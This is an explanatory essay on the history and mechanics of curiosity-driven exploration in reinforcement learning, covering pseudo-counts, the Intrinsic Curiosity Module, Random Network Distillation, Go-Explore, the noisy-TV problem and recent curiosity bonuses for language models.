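From the end of 2008 to April 2013, the European Commission funded a project that brought several of these people together. According to CORDIS, the Commission's research database, the project aimed to develop a robot that learns skills through intrinsic motivation and later reuses them for tasks that people set. The researchers planned to demonstrate this on iCub, a humanoid robot, and to base some of their models on experiments with monkeys, children and adults. *IM-CLeVeR*, by the Rome cognitive-science institute ISTC-CNR, lists Schmidhuber's institute in Lugano and neuroscientists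 in Sheffield among the partners, and Barto as an associate of ISTC-CNR.

In the month the project ended, Springer published a book on the same subject, *Intrinsically Motivated Learning in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Baldassarre and Mirolli, 2013). It has chapters by Barto, Schmidhuber, the Sheffield neuroscientist Peter Redgrave and Peter Dayan, whose work on dopamine and exploration had influenced the playroom agent. In their overview, *Intrinsically Motivated Learning Systems*, Baldassarre and Mirolli present the book as the first to cover the whole of an emerging field, which they assign to cognitive science rather than machine learning. Machine-learning researchers had no particular reason to read it, but at least one group did, since an influential deep RL paper cited Barto's chapter three years later.

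### What the deep RL papers cited

The phrase "intrinsically motivated reinforcement learning" returned to a NIPS title in 2015, when Shakir Mohamed and Danilo Rezende published a method for using empowerment as a reward. Around the same time, Bradly Stadie's group rewarded deep RL agents for prediction error, and Rein Houthooft's group rewarded them for information about how their environment works. Two of the best-known deep RL papers on curiosity show a good deal of knowledge of the older work, which suggests that deep RL researchers did not reinvent the idea.

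The first was *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016), by Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They cite Schmidhuber, the 2007 IAC paper by Oudeyer and colleagues, and Barto's chapter for the idea that an agent should explore what surprises it. Their references also include the 2004 NIPS paper and Lopes and colleagues. They thank Oudeyer for pointing out connections to the literature, which suggests that they may have added some of these links after designing the method.

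Bellemare and colleagues took the bonus β / √N from the theorists Strehl and Littman and replaced the visit count N with an estimate that also works for game screens the agent has never seen. They then proved that this estimate is closely related to information gain, which they treat as a measure of learning progress, and concluded that counting and intrinsic motivation are "two sides of the same coin". They argued against using information gain directly because a bonus based on it shrinks at least as fast as 1/N, and Kolter and Ng had shown that such bonuses explore too little for the usual guarantee.

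Bellemare and colleagues suspected that intrinsic motivation had been slow to catch on because it lacked theoretical foundations. Barto's group had said much the same twelve years earlier. Bellemare's paper summarizes learning progress more simply than the roboticists did, as the error on some event before one new observation minus the error after it. It cites the IAC paper but leaves out the averaging over many errors that IAC does.

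The second paper is *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), by Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley. They reward the agent for prediction error, but only about things that affect it or that it can affect. They call curiosity a well-studied topic "in the reinforcement learning literature" and refer readers to two papers by Oudeyer and his colleagues for a summary. A reader could follow these references without realising that they lead to another field, developmental robotics. They cite Schmidhuber for the example of the television showing noise.

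Pathak and colleagues knew that learning progress had been proposed as a remedy for such noise, but they rejected it, saying that nobody had a computationally feasible way to measure it. Yet they cite Lopes and colleagues twice, once among methods that seek novel states and once for the difficulty of estimating what is learnable, without mentioning that the 2012 paper measures learning progress. Their objection is reasonable for images, since refitting a large neural network with each observation left out in turn would be very slow. But it is too broad, because IAC had measured progress on a real robot with simple averages.

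| Paper | Developmental work cited | Purpose of the citation |
|---|---|---|
| Chentanez and colleagues, 2004 | Kaplan and Oudeyer; Weng and colleagues in *Science* | An agent needs a long period of development |
| Lopes and colleagues, 2012 | Oudeyer and colleagues; Baranes and Oudeyer | Learning progress has worked on robots |
| Bellemare and colleagues, 2016 | Oudeyer and colleagues; Barto's 2013 chapter | Surprise can guide exploration |
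| Pathak and colleagues, 2017 | Oudeyer and Kaplan; Oudeyer and colleagues | Summary of earlier research on curiosity |

Two deep RL papers are a small sample, and a reference list shows what researchers knew about when they published, not where they got the idea. Still, simple reinvention doesn't fit, because both groups knew the roboticists' work and took its vocabulary and general argument, but not its algorithm. Bellemare's group used a formula from learning theory, and the reward Pathak's group used is closest to Schmidhuber's of 1990, which is older than developmental robotics.

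### Transfer or convergence?

Two surveys from inside the field describe this history differently. *Intrinsic Motivations and Open-ended Learning* (Baldassarre, 2019) describes a transfer from developmental robotics to machine learning. In his account, Schmidhuber first turned intrinsic motivation into a program, and Barto's group linked it to RL. Developmental roboticists then developed the ideas in the journal TAMD and at the ICDL and EpiRob conferences. Machine-learning researchers took them up later, encouraged by the success of deep neural networks. His example of this later work is the paper by Bellemare's group.

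That example only partly fits his account. His short history omits the count-based theorists, whose formula Bellemare's group used, although he later cites R-MAX as a source of novelty bonuses. His own classification raises the same difficulty, because he reserves "epistemic" for motivations that measure what an agent has learned. He puts visit counts in a separate category because they measure only how often something has happened.

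In the survey *Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Colas and colleagues describe developmental robotics and deep RL converging in a new field, "developmental machine learning". The field keeps the roboticists' original problem of how a machine can build up an open-ended repertoire of skills by itself, but works on it with deep RL algorithms. Baldassarre's history instead describes machine learning taking over ideas from robotics.

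The surveys differ partly because they consider different kinds of agents. Colas and colleagues review agents that set their own goals, which continue the project of developmental robotics with new tools. The agents of Bellemare's group play Atari games, and their curiosity helps them find points that are hard to reach. Their curiosity reward would be familiar to a roboticist who wanted a machine to develop like a child, but it serves a different purpose.

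## How did deep reinforcement learning turn curiosity into an exploration bonus?

By 2015 a deep RL program could learn dozens of Atari games from the screen and the score alone, exploring only by pressing random buttons some of the time. Random exploration failed in games such as *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player may need hundreds of exact moves through rooms full of traps to get from one reward to the next. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017), by Georg Ostrovski, Bellemare and two colleagues, attributes the revival of intrinsic motivation in RL largely to dissatisfaction with random exploration. Deep RL researchers therefore judged each new form of curiosity by how well it helped programs find rare rewards.

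### Counting screens that never repeat

The theorists' bonus of β / √N needs N, the number of earlier visits. In a video game N is almost always zero, because the same screen rarely comes up twice. Bellemare and colleagues therefore started from a density model, a program that learns from the screens so far and gives every possible screen a probability. Let p be the probability of a screen just before the agent sees it, and p′ the probability of the same screen just after the model has learned from it. If the model simply kept a tally, with N earlier sightings among n screens, the two probabilities would be

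p = N / n  and  p′ = (N + 1) / (n + 1)

A real density model keeps no tally, but we can treat N and n as unknowns and ask which values would give these two probabilities. The first equation gives n = N / p. Substituting this into the second and solving for N gives the pseudo-count:

N = p(1 − p′) / (p′ − p)

Suppose the model gives a screen a probability of 0.02 before training on it and 0.03 afterwards. The pseudo-count is then N = 0.02 × 0.97 / 0.01 = 1.94, so the agent treats the screen as if it had appeared about twice, even if this exact screen is new. If the probability had risen only to 0.0201, the pseudo-count would be about 196, because such a small change implies that the model has already been trained on many similar screens.

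The bonus in the Atari experiments was 0.05 / √(N + 0.01), where N is the screen's pseudo-count and the 0.01 prevents division by zero. The bonus is 0.5 for a completely new screen, 0.036 for the screen in the example, and 0.005 for a screen with a pseudo-count of 100.

Bellemare and colleagues used a crude density model that worked on shrunken grey images and ignored their order. They tested the pseudo-count on *Freeway*, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was close to zero the first time and then grew in step with the real number of crossings, even though the cars were in different places each time. The pseudo-count was only a fraction of the true count, but a bonus mainly has to rank screens from rare to common.

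The link to curiosity is a theorem about information gain, which measures how far an observation shifts a model's belief among competing hypotheses. For density models that average over many simpler models, and never lower the probability of something they have just seen, Bellemare and colleagues proved that

information gain ≤ log p′ − log p ≤ 1 / N

In the example, the middle term, called prediction gain, is 0.41 and 1 / N is 0.52. Prediction gain is also never larger than 1 / √N, so a bonus based on 1 / √N encourages at least as much exploration as one based on information gain. But the inequality sets only an upper limit on information gain, so a high pseudo-count means that there is little left to learn from a screen, while a low one doesn't mean that there is much. The theorem also concerns knowledge of which screens are common, and a density model contains nothing about actions, whereas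 Oudeyer's robots learned what their actions would do.

The results on *Montezuma's Revenge* made the method famous. Most published agents scored close to zero and never saw most of the first level's 24 rooms. With the bonus, the agent learned within 50 million frames to pass consistently through 15 rooms, and one run reached a steady 6,600 points by 100 million frames. The benefit was less dramatic elsewhere, since pressing random buttons explores many Atari games well enough. Bellemare and colleagues also added the bonus to A3C, another standard deep RL method, and trained it on 60 games. The bonus cut from 15 to 10 the number of games in which A3C failed to do clearly better than random play.

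### Predicting only what concerns the agent

Pathak and colleagues reward an agent for prediction errors only about things that it controls or that can affect it, such as another driver's car. The reward should exclude things like leaves moving in the wind. Nobody can predict every pixel of the leaves, so an agent rewarded for errors in predicting pixels would never stop earning reward by watching them.

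Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module does this with a learned summary of the screen. One network turns each screen s into a list of numbers φ(s), 288 of them in the experiments. An inverse model receives the summaries of two successive screens and guesses which action the agent took in between. Both networks learn from the wrong guesses. Because the movement of the leaves doesn't help anyone guess which button the agent pressed, the summary has no reason to include it. A forward model then receives the current summary and the action, and predicts the next summary. The intrinsic reward is

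r = (η / 2) · ‖predicted φ(next screen) − actual φ(next screen)‖²

where η sets the size of the reward. With a summary of only two numbers, a prediction of (0.2, 0.5) and an outcome of (0.6, 0.2), the squared distance is 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25 and the reward is 0.125η. The agent learns from the sum of this reward and any reward from the game.

The inverse model clearly favours what the agent controls, but it may not capture another driver's car, since a car that hits the agent may not help to identify which button the agent pressed. Pathak later conceded, in a study with OpenAI researchers, that summaries learned this way may leave out important things the agent cannot immediately affect.

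The main test was a nine-room maze in the game *Doom*, where the game's only reward was one point for finding a vest. When the agent started about 270 steps from the vest, A3C alone never learned to find it, while A3C with the curiosity module always did. To check that this was not just an effect of extra reward, the researchers replaced the curiosity reward with random numbers, and no agent reached the vest. From about 350 steps away, the curious agent succeeded in 66% of runs, which probably means two out of three, since they ran each algorithm three times. In another test, they covered 40% of the screen with white noise. The curious agent still got a perfect score, while a version that predicted raw pixels did much worse. But the agent could not affect this noise, so the test did not include the harder case of randomness that the agent can switch on.

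They also trained an agent on *Super Mario Bros.* with no reward from the game. It got through more than 30% of the first level and learned to kill or dodge enemies, probably because dying sent it back to scenes it could already predict. It then got stuck at a pit that takes 15 to 20 exact key presses to cross. They also moved a trained agent to the third level, where it soon met an obstacle it could not pass. Further training on curiosity alone reduced its average distance from 319 to 98. Schmidhuber intended boredom to send a program on to something else, but this agent couldn't get past the obstacle, and its policy decayed because it had almost no reward left to learn from.

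### Fifty-four environments without a score

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested how far an agent gets on curiosity alone. The team came from OpenAI, Berkeley and the University of Edinburgh, and Pathak was one of its three lead authors. They chose 54 environments: 48 Atari games, *Super Mario Bros.*, a two-player version of *Pong*, two simulated robot tasks and two versions of a 3D maze. The agents' only reward was the forward model's squared error. The researchers used game scores only to measure progress, and they removed the signal that a game has ended because it reveals information about the score.

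"Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning" compared four kinds of summary of the agent's observations for the forward model to predict. It argued that a good summary should be small, contain everything important, and stay the same during training. If the summary changes, the reward changes for reasons unrelated to the world.

| What the forward model predicts | Expected weakness | Result |
|---|---|---|
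| Raw pixels | Too many irrelevant details | Poor in every environment |
| Features from a fixed random network | May miss something important | Good, and simplest to use |
| Features from an autoencoder, a network that compresses images | Change during training | Never better than random or inverse-model features, and somewhat unstable |
| Features from Pathak's inverse model | Change during training, and may miss what the agent cannot control | Good, and better on new *Mario* levels |

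The success of the random network, which learns nothing, surprised the researchers. They suggested that popular test games may be visually simpler than people think.

Curious agents with inverse-model features scored more points than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games, and those with random features did so in 70%. (The figures are about 71% and 67% in an appendix that covers most of the training period.) In *Breakout*, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, some curious agents scored about as well as agents trained on the score. Each broken brick makes the pattern more complicated and harder to predict, and losing the last life brings back the familiar full wall. In *Mario*, an agent trained on 2,048 copies of the game at once discovered 11 levels and defeated bosses.

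In other games, including *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, the curious agents did worse than random play. Burda and colleagues attribute this either to a score that has little to do with novelty or to poor exploration. *Pong* is an example of the first. The agent learned to keep the ball in play as long as possible instead of winning points, and when two curious agents played each other, the rallies became so long that the Atari emulator broke down.

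Burda and colleagues attribute the generally good results to game design. Designers keep players interested by introducing something new at each level, so an agent that seeks novelty tends to make progress and collect points. This explanation is plausible and fits *Breakout* and *Mario*, but the study doesn't test it, which would require environments that weren't designed to interest anyone. Random play is also a low standard, and the curious agents did not beat it in about a quarter of the games. The results support curiosity as a guide in environments built to reward it, which are a poor sample of the places where a robot might work. The researchers also tested the idea of the television showing noise by putting a television in the maze, with a button for changing the channel, and learning slowed drastically.

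### How curious agents lose their way

Early in 2019, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues at Uber argued in *Go-Explore* that exploration bonuses have a problem called detachment, which is unrelated to noise. They argued that an agent uses up intrinsic reward as it explores, which can cut it off from areas it has not finished exploring. In their example, an agent starts between two mazes. It explores half of the west maze, wanders by chance into the east maze, and explores all of that. The rest of the west maze is still full of reward, but the agent has already used up the rewards along the path to it, and its network has probably forgotten the way.

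Their other objection, derailment, is that an agent's random actions can stop it from getting back to a promising place. Curious agents still need some random actions to discover anything new. If reaching a certain ledge takes 100 exact moves and the agent acts at random 5% of the time, it will complete the sequence without a random action in only about 0.6% of its attempts (0.95¹⁰⁰), and longer routes lower that rate further. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* accepts both problems and suggests hierarchies of skills as one remedy for detachment.

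Ecoffet and colleagues' Go-Explore algorithm keeps an archive of places it has reached instead of using an exploration bonus. It shrinks each screen to 11 by 8 pixels with a few shades of grey and groups screens that then look the same into one "cell". It picks a cell from the archive, favouring those it has seldom visited, and returns there without exploring on the way. It then acts at random and adds any new cells it finds to the archive. The easiest way to return to a cell is to reload a saved state of the game. Afterwards, a neural network learns from the best routes until it can play reliably when the game includes some randomness.

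On *Montezuma's Revenge*, the best agents with intrinsic rewards at the time averaged about 11,500 points. One of them used Random Network Distillation, which gives an agent a bonus for errors in predicting the output of a fixed random network. Go-Explore averaged 43,763. When the researchers also gave its exploration phase the character's position, the room, the level and the keys held, the average rose to 666,474. On *Pitfall*, no curious agent had scored above zero under the usual test conditions. Go-Explore also found no reward there without this kind of information, but averaged 59,494 with it.

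The comparison was not entirely fair, because the curious agents could not reload a saved game, and a robot can't return the real world to an earlier state. Ecoffet and colleagues described a version of this weakness. In a simulation where the cars always move the same way, their algorithm could learn to run across a busy highway instead of using the bridge, and that route would be worthless in real traffic. Some of the points in the runs without extra information also came from a bug in the game's treasure rooms.

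*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) made a closer comparison. A simulated robot arm had to put an object on a particular shelf, in some cases behind a latched door, and was rewarded only for succeeding. Go-Explore found solutions for all four shelves. An agent with a count-based bonus, using the same division of the world into cells, found no reward in a billion frames, 50 times as many as Go-Explore needed. It received bonuses for touching the object but never learned to grasp it reliably, which the researchers attribute to derailment. Go-Explore could still reload saved simulator states here, so the experiment doesn't show how much of its advantage came from that. The paper also describes a version that needs no saved states because it returns to a cell with a goal-conditioned policy, a network that takes the goal as an input.

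Detachment was unlikely to arise on Oudeyer's play mat, where the robot could return to any activity in one step. A reward that runs out was useful there because it moved the robot on to the next activity, but in a large game it can leave half a maze unexplored.

### From growing up to scoring points

Oudeyer and colleagues had judged their robot by the order in which its activities appeared, while deep RL researchers counted rooms, points and frames of training. Bellemare and colleagues wrote that research on intrinsic motivation had been "answering a different scientific question" from the count-based theorists, and then used intrinsic motivation to address the theorists' question.

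Curiosity became a temporary aid to earning the game's reward. Burda and colleagues combined the game's reward with a curiosity reward in five Atari games, giving them weights of 1 and 0.01. The bonus improved the score in four of the games, with three runs each, though the differences were small. In 2019, Ecoffet and colleagues complained that agents trained with intrinsic rewards keep walking into dead ends and jumping unnecessarily, because jumping produces screens they could not otherwise see. They recommended a final phase of training on the game's own reward to remove such habits.

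Penalties meant to encourage caution can similarly discourage exploration. Suppose a robot is searching for survivors after a disaster, and its designers also penalize it for damaging itself. It may learn not to explore at all, since early exploration is much more likely to cause damage than to find anyone. Ecoffet and colleagues, who give this example, present the penalty as a misleading reward that a good exploration method has to overcome. They identify a real difficulty, but they treat damage as an obstacle to exploration and say little about when the robot should hold back.

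The older purpose remained. Pathak and colleagues listed three uses for curiosity: finding rare rewards, gaining new knowledge and learning skills that may help later. In their experiments, an agent that had first explored one *Doom* map out of curiosity learned to find the vest on another map faster than an agent that started from scratch. Burda and colleagues wrote that their wider goal was to use many environments without rewards to improve performance on "a task of interest". This resembles the long childhood that the roboticists wanted for their machines, except that someone else still chooses the final task.

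### Bonuses for language models

Since 2025, researchers have added curiosity bonuses to the training of large language models. In a common form of RL for these models, the model writes out its reasoning and an answer to a mathematics problem, and a program checks the answer. GRPO, a widely used method, generates a group of answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every answer is wrong, the scores are equal and the model learns nothing. If some are right, the model may soon repeat one style of solution and stop trying others.

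The methods from Atari do not transfer easily to language models. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) notes that simple counts do not suit the large space of possible texts, and that the Intrinsic Curiosity Module and Random Network Distillation need extra networks. In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) tried turning each answer into a short code and counting the codes. Most answers got the same code or a neighbouring one, so the counts did not distinguish between lines of reasoning.

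Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) point out a more basic difference in *Count Counts*. When a model solves a problem without outside tools, the next state is the text so far plus the token the model has just written. A forward model would predict this perfectly, so a reward for its errors would always be zero. It is still uncertain whether the text will lead to a correct answer. The new methods therefore reward unfamiliar answers, but they measure unfamiliarity in different ways.

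Dai and colleagues use the model's own probabilities. For an answer of T tokens, the bonus B is the average of −log(probability) over the tokens. If the model gave every token a probability of 0.9, B is 0.11, and if it gave every token 0.5, B is 0.69. Nonsense is improbable too, so a model could earn this bonus by writing badly. To prevent this, they limit the bonus to a fraction of the ordinary reward r:

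total reward = r + ω · min(|r| / κ, α · B)

α scales the bonus, κ sets its limit, and ω shrinks during training. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, κ is 3 and ω is 1, then a wrong answer gets at most −0.67, however unusual it is. Among wrong answers, the ones the model was most confident about get the lowest total. Dai and colleagues also tested a bonus for disagreement among several networks that estimate how likely the model is to succeed. They cite a review by developmental psychologists when comparing their approach to curiosity in early childhood. They also list the Intrinsic Curiosity Module and Random Network Distillation among their predecessors.

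Gao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Navigate the Unknown*, adapted Random Network Distillation for language models. The bonus is a network's prediction error, which is large for kinds of answers the network has rarely been trained on. Computing it after every token worked badly. Five answers to one problem produced 2,434 partial texts, most of them short, so the network was trained on too few long ones. They therefore gave one bonus per complete answer, and only if it was wrong. This rewards the model for making new mistakes instead of repeating old ones, and the total bonus shrinks as the model gets more answers right.

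Zhang and colleagues brought back the pseudo-count in another form. Each time a state occurs, their program flips a set of coins, scores each as +1 or −1, and trains a network to predict the results. The best prediction is the average of all the flips for that state so far. The square of this average is 1 after one visit and, on average, 1/n after n visits, so the network's squared output can be used to estimate the count. They add up the squared outputs over the whole answer and take the square root. An answer of 100 new tokens gets a bonus of 10, whereas adding a bonus for each token would give 100 and encourage long answers. They also discard weak and isolated signals. They report better results than strong baselines on mathematics and on writing database queries.

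| Bonus | Test | Accuracy without | Accuracy with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues, improbable answers (GRPO) | Average of four mathematics tests | 48.2% | 50.6% |
| Dai and colleagues, disagreement among 16 estimates (PPO) | Average of four mathematics tests | 46.5% | 48.6% |
| Gao and colleagues, unfamiliar wrong answers (GRPO) | GSM8K, school word problems | 80.8% | 82.5% |
| Gao and colleagues, unfamiliar wrong answers (GRPO) | Countdown-34, number puzzles | 67.1% | 71.3% |

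PPO is an older RL method that trains a separate network to estimate future reward. These gains are small compared with those in *Montezuma's Revenge*, and the models are small, with three and four billion parameters. The first bonus in the table raised accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, from 20.8% to 23.3%, or less than one extra problem. Dai and colleagues average over 16 answers to each problem rather than over repeated training runs, so chance could explain some of the difference. Gao and colleagues report a gain of 22.23% on AIME 2024, but they usually state gains relative to the starting score, so accuracy probably rose by far fewer than 22 points.

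The curiosity bonus also has to be temporary to help these models. When Dai and colleagues kept it at full strength throughout training, the average was 48.2%, the same as with no bonus. The best schedule kept the bonus strong early and then removed it abruptly.

### Is this still curiosity?

The term "intrinsic reward" has come to be used more loosely as the methods have spread. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) uses it for rewards computed without checking whether the model's answers are correct. Training on them makes the model more certain of what it already tended to say, which helps when its confidence tracks correctness but otherwise reinforces its mistakes. These rewards are intrinsic in that the model produces them, but their effect is nearly the opposite of curiosity.

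The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) lists rewards for novelty or curiosity as one of several exploration strategies. Another is curriculum learning, which includes choosing problems that the model can learn from at its current level. This is close to what Oudeyer and Kaplan wanted from learning progress, but the survey presents it as a way to arrange training problems, not as a form of curiosity.

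*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, November 2026), which Schmidhuber co-wrote, argues that current language-model agents "explore stochastically", varying what they write without improving a model of the world they act in. It holds that a curious agent must predict how its environment responds to its actions, improve those predictions during the task, choose actions that it expects to improve them, and keep what it has learned. It criticises the bonus of Dai and colleagues for measuring how surprising the model's own text is, when curiosity should concern the environment.

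For a mathematics problem without tools, this is mainly an objection to the name, since no environment responds. It matters more for agents that run experiments. Amayuelas and colleagues imagine an agent investigating a new material. It could try varied ideas in any order, or keep several hypotheses, predict what each implies, and run the experiment that best distinguishes them. They offer criteria for the second approach but no new mechanism for meeting them. For open-ended work, they also require the agent to decide for itself what is worth investigating.

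## Why did the noisy-TV problem return after it had been described?

Deep RL researchers had read about the noisy-TV problem before their own agents ran into it. Schmidhuber had changed his reward in 1991 because noise traps an agent that seeks prediction error, and IAC was partly a response to the same trap. The problem returned when researchers went back to rewarding prediction error. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022) credit Pathak's curiosity module with reviving interest in that reward in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*. The reward took little computation, even from images. The games that researchers used as tests contain little randomness, so the old objection looked mostly theoretical.

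### Where the television came from

The noisy-TV problem was described before anyone illustrated it with a television. Schmidhuber's 1991 experiment used a grid world with random reactions, and the television showing "snow" seems to appear first in the roboticists' 2004 paper on the Playground Experiment. In *Developmental Robotics, Optimal Artificial Curiosity, Creativity, Music, and the Fine Arts* (2006), Schmidhuber made the same point without a television: babies and scientists lose interest in predictable things and in things they expect to stay unpredictable despite some effort. In *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007), he imagined one agent that always stays in the dark and another that sits in front of a screen full of white noise. Neither has anything to learn, because the darkness never changes and the noise never repeats.

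Deep RL researchers adopted the noisy-TV example but gradually lost track of its source. Pathak's group credited it to Schmidhuber in 2017. In 2018 Burda and colleagues called it "a common thought experiment". In *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), Hou, An and Du cite Burda for the name and Schmidhuber as evidence that the issue is well known, but do not mention the roboticists' television example.

### A television with a remote control

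Burda and colleagues saw no sign of the noisy-TV trap in the games of their large-scale study, so they tested for it in a 3D maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room farthest from the goal and could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. Its only reward from the task was one point for reaching the goal. Agents without a curiosity bonus never reached the goal, while agents with one usually learned to reach it every time.

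The researchers then added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, whether the features came from the inverse model or from a fixed random network. With much longer training, some agents still learned to reach the goal reliably.

Pathak's inverse model probably no longer protected the agent because the agent now had a remote control. In Pathak's test, white noise did not help the model predict which button the agent had pressed, so the model could ignore it. A change of channel does show which button was pressed, so keeping the television in the summary helps the model. The agent can then cause prediction errors at any time by changing the channel.

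A better forward model would not solve the problem, because even a perfect model makes errors when the outcome is random, as Burda and colleagues point out. The average reward then equals the entropy of the outcome, a measure of its uncertainty. They add that a weak model or a partial view of the world can have the same effect. Oudeyer and colleagues had made the same point about the robot that keeps driving into a wall. Burda's group knew at least some of this literature, since they cite Lopes and colleagues and recommend *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Oudeyer, 2018), a review that covers the experiments in developmental robotics.

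### Random Network Distillation

Two months later, OpenAI researchers proposed a way to avoid the problem. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), by Burda, Edwards and colleagues, keeps prediction error as the reward but changes what the agent predicts.

The method, RND for short, uses two neural networks. The target network has random weights that never change. It turns each screen x into a list of numbers f(x), which mean nothing in particular. The predictor network trains on the screens the agent has seen and tries to produce the same numbers. The bonus is its squared error:

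r = ‖predictor(x) − f(x)‖²

Suppose the target turns a screen into (0.3, −0.7) and the predictor outputs (0.1, −0.2). The bonus is 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.29. After training on many similar screens, the predictor might output (0.29, −0.68), and the bonus would fall to 0.0005. Neural networks usually make smaller errors on inputs that resemble their training data, so the error indicates how unfamiliar a screen is.

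The method would fail if the predictor learned to copy the target on every possible input, because then nothing would look new. Burda and colleagues checked for this by training a predictor on images of handwritten digits, mostly zeros, with varying numbers of examples of one other digit. Its error on new examples of that digit fell as the number of training examples of it rose, as a measure of novelty should.

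They list four reasons why a prediction can be wrong, and argue that only the first is a good reason to explore.

| Source of error | Forward model | RND |
|---|---|---|
| Few similar examples so far | Present | Present, and the intended source of the bonus |
| Random outcomes | Present, and the cause of the noisy-TV problem | Absent, because the target gives the same output whenever it gets the same screen |
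| Missing information, or a model too simple for the task | Present | Absent, because the predictor sees the same screen as the target and can have the same design |
| Training that fails to find the best available predictor | Present | Present |

The drawback is that RND's predictor learns nothing about what actions do. A robot trained this way could detect which sights are new to it, but would have no model of what happens when it bites or hits something. That hardly matters to someone who wants a high score, but it would have mattered to the roboticists, whose main aim was for the robot to gain that knowledge.

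### An agent stuck between two rooms

Burda and colleagues compared the two kinds of bonus by keeping everything else about the agent the same. The alternative agent predicted the random features of the next screen from the current screen and its action. A third agent, trained with the standard method PPO, had no bonus.

| Game | No bonus | Forward-dynamics bonus | RND | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
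| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| *Private Eye* | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| *Venture* | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| *Gravitar* | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| *Solaris* | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| *Pitfall* | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

In *Montezuma's Revenge* the forward-dynamics agent scored less than an agent with no curiosity. The researchers watched it play and saw it moving back and forth between two rooms. The cause was a setting called sticky actions, in which the game sometimes repeats the agent's last action instead of carrying out the new one. Researchers use it to stop agents from memorising a fixed sequence of moves. At the edge of a room, the agent could not know whether its next step would take it across. The prediction error there never went away, so crossing between rooms kept the agent's attention as a noisy TV would.

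In its announcement of RND, OpenAI said it had considered the noisy-TV problem "a concern in theory" but had expected curiosity to work in largely deterministic games such as this one. The researchers knew about the problem but misjudged where it would apply, since their test procedure had added randomness to the game.

RND helped most in *Montezuma's Revenge*, *Private Eye* and *Venture*, and not at all in *Pitfall* or *Solaris*. With 1,024 copies of the game running in parallel, its average score in *Montezuma's Revenge* rose to 10,070. In one longer run with fewer copies, the agent visited all 24 rooms of the first level. It tended to play with deadly obstacles, but its main weakness was planning. Finishing the level requires saving two of the four keys for the last two doors, and the bonus gave the agent too little incentive to leave easier doors shut.

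### Was learning progress too expensive?

Burda and colleagues cite Schmidhuber's 1991 program, the IAC paper and Lopes and colleagues as earlier methods that avoid noise by measuring improvement, but set them aside as "computationally expensive and hence difficult to scale".

This claim had some merit. The standard RND experiments ran 128 copies of a game in parallel for almost two billion frames. That scale rules out the repeated refitting that Lopes and colleagues relied on, whereas RND needs only one pass through its networks for each batch of screens. IAC needs little computation, but it divides the world into regions by splitting on one sensor reading at a time, and splitting on the brightness of a single pixel would rarely separate one kind of situation from another.

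Still, the paper tests no agent that measures learning progress, so it gives no evidence of how much compute one would have needed or how well it would have scored. It also describes all learning-progress methods as measuring how much a model improves "upon seeing a new datapoint". That description fits Schmidhuber's 1991 program but leaves out IAC's averaging over many visits, the part that dealt with noise most directly.

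Choosing RND was reasonable in 2018, given its scores and how simple it was to build. The general claim that learning progress doesn't scale had much weaker support. Nobody had shown that using learning progress required regions or repeated refitting, and later researchers used it without either.

### Screens that never repeat

OpenAI also announced that RND's design made it "immune to the noisy-TV problem". Mavor-Parker and colleagues tested this in a small grid world of connected rooms, where one otherwise useless action filled about half of the agent's next observation with random values. RND explored well without this noise and poorly with it. The noise also trapped an agent rewarded for pixel prediction error.

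RND gives each prediction problem a fixed answer, but the environment can still produce new problems. If a television has thirty still pictures, the predictor soon learns the target's output for all thirty and the bonus fades. White noise produces a different screen every time, so the predictor always lacks similar examples, and the source of error that the table lists as useful never runs out. Mavor-Parker and colleagues suggest much the same explanation, that the method fails when the trap contains many new states.

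Ensembles had the same weakness. In this approach, an agent trains several forward models and gets a reward when their predictions disagree. In theory, well-trained models should agree even about noise, because they all predict the average. This worked for the television in the grid world but failed in *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders*, where the extra action replaced the next frame with random photographs.

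The remedy that Mavor-Parker and colleagues propose is to predict the noise and subtract it. Their network predicts the next observation and also the variance, how far the outcome is likely to stray from that prediction:

r = ‖outcome − prediction‖² − η · predicted variance

where η sets the weight of the second term. Take a patch of 200 pixels, each randomly black (0) or white (1). The best prediction is 0.5 for every pixel, so the squared error is 200 × 0.25 = 50. Once the network has learned to expect a variance of 50, the reward with η = 1 is zero, and the television is dull.

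In the grid world and in both games, agents with this reward explored well with the television present, but their success depended on good settings. In one grid-world test, changing a single setting from 0.1 to 1, which made the network less likely to predict noise, cut the number of new states found from 92 to 5. The researchers also warn that predicted variance may be unreliable in unfamiliar places, where exploration most depends on it.

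Mavor-Parker and colleagues also found a natural noisy TV in videos that Pathak's group had released of a curious agent playing *Bank Heist*. Each time the player's car leaves the maze through the side of the screen, the banks reappear in random places. The agent kept driving in and out and dropping dynamite because it could predict neither the banks nor the explosions. They expect such traps outside games too, such as a curious warehouse robot that stands watching another robot because it doesn't understand what the other is trying to do.

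### Learning progress returns

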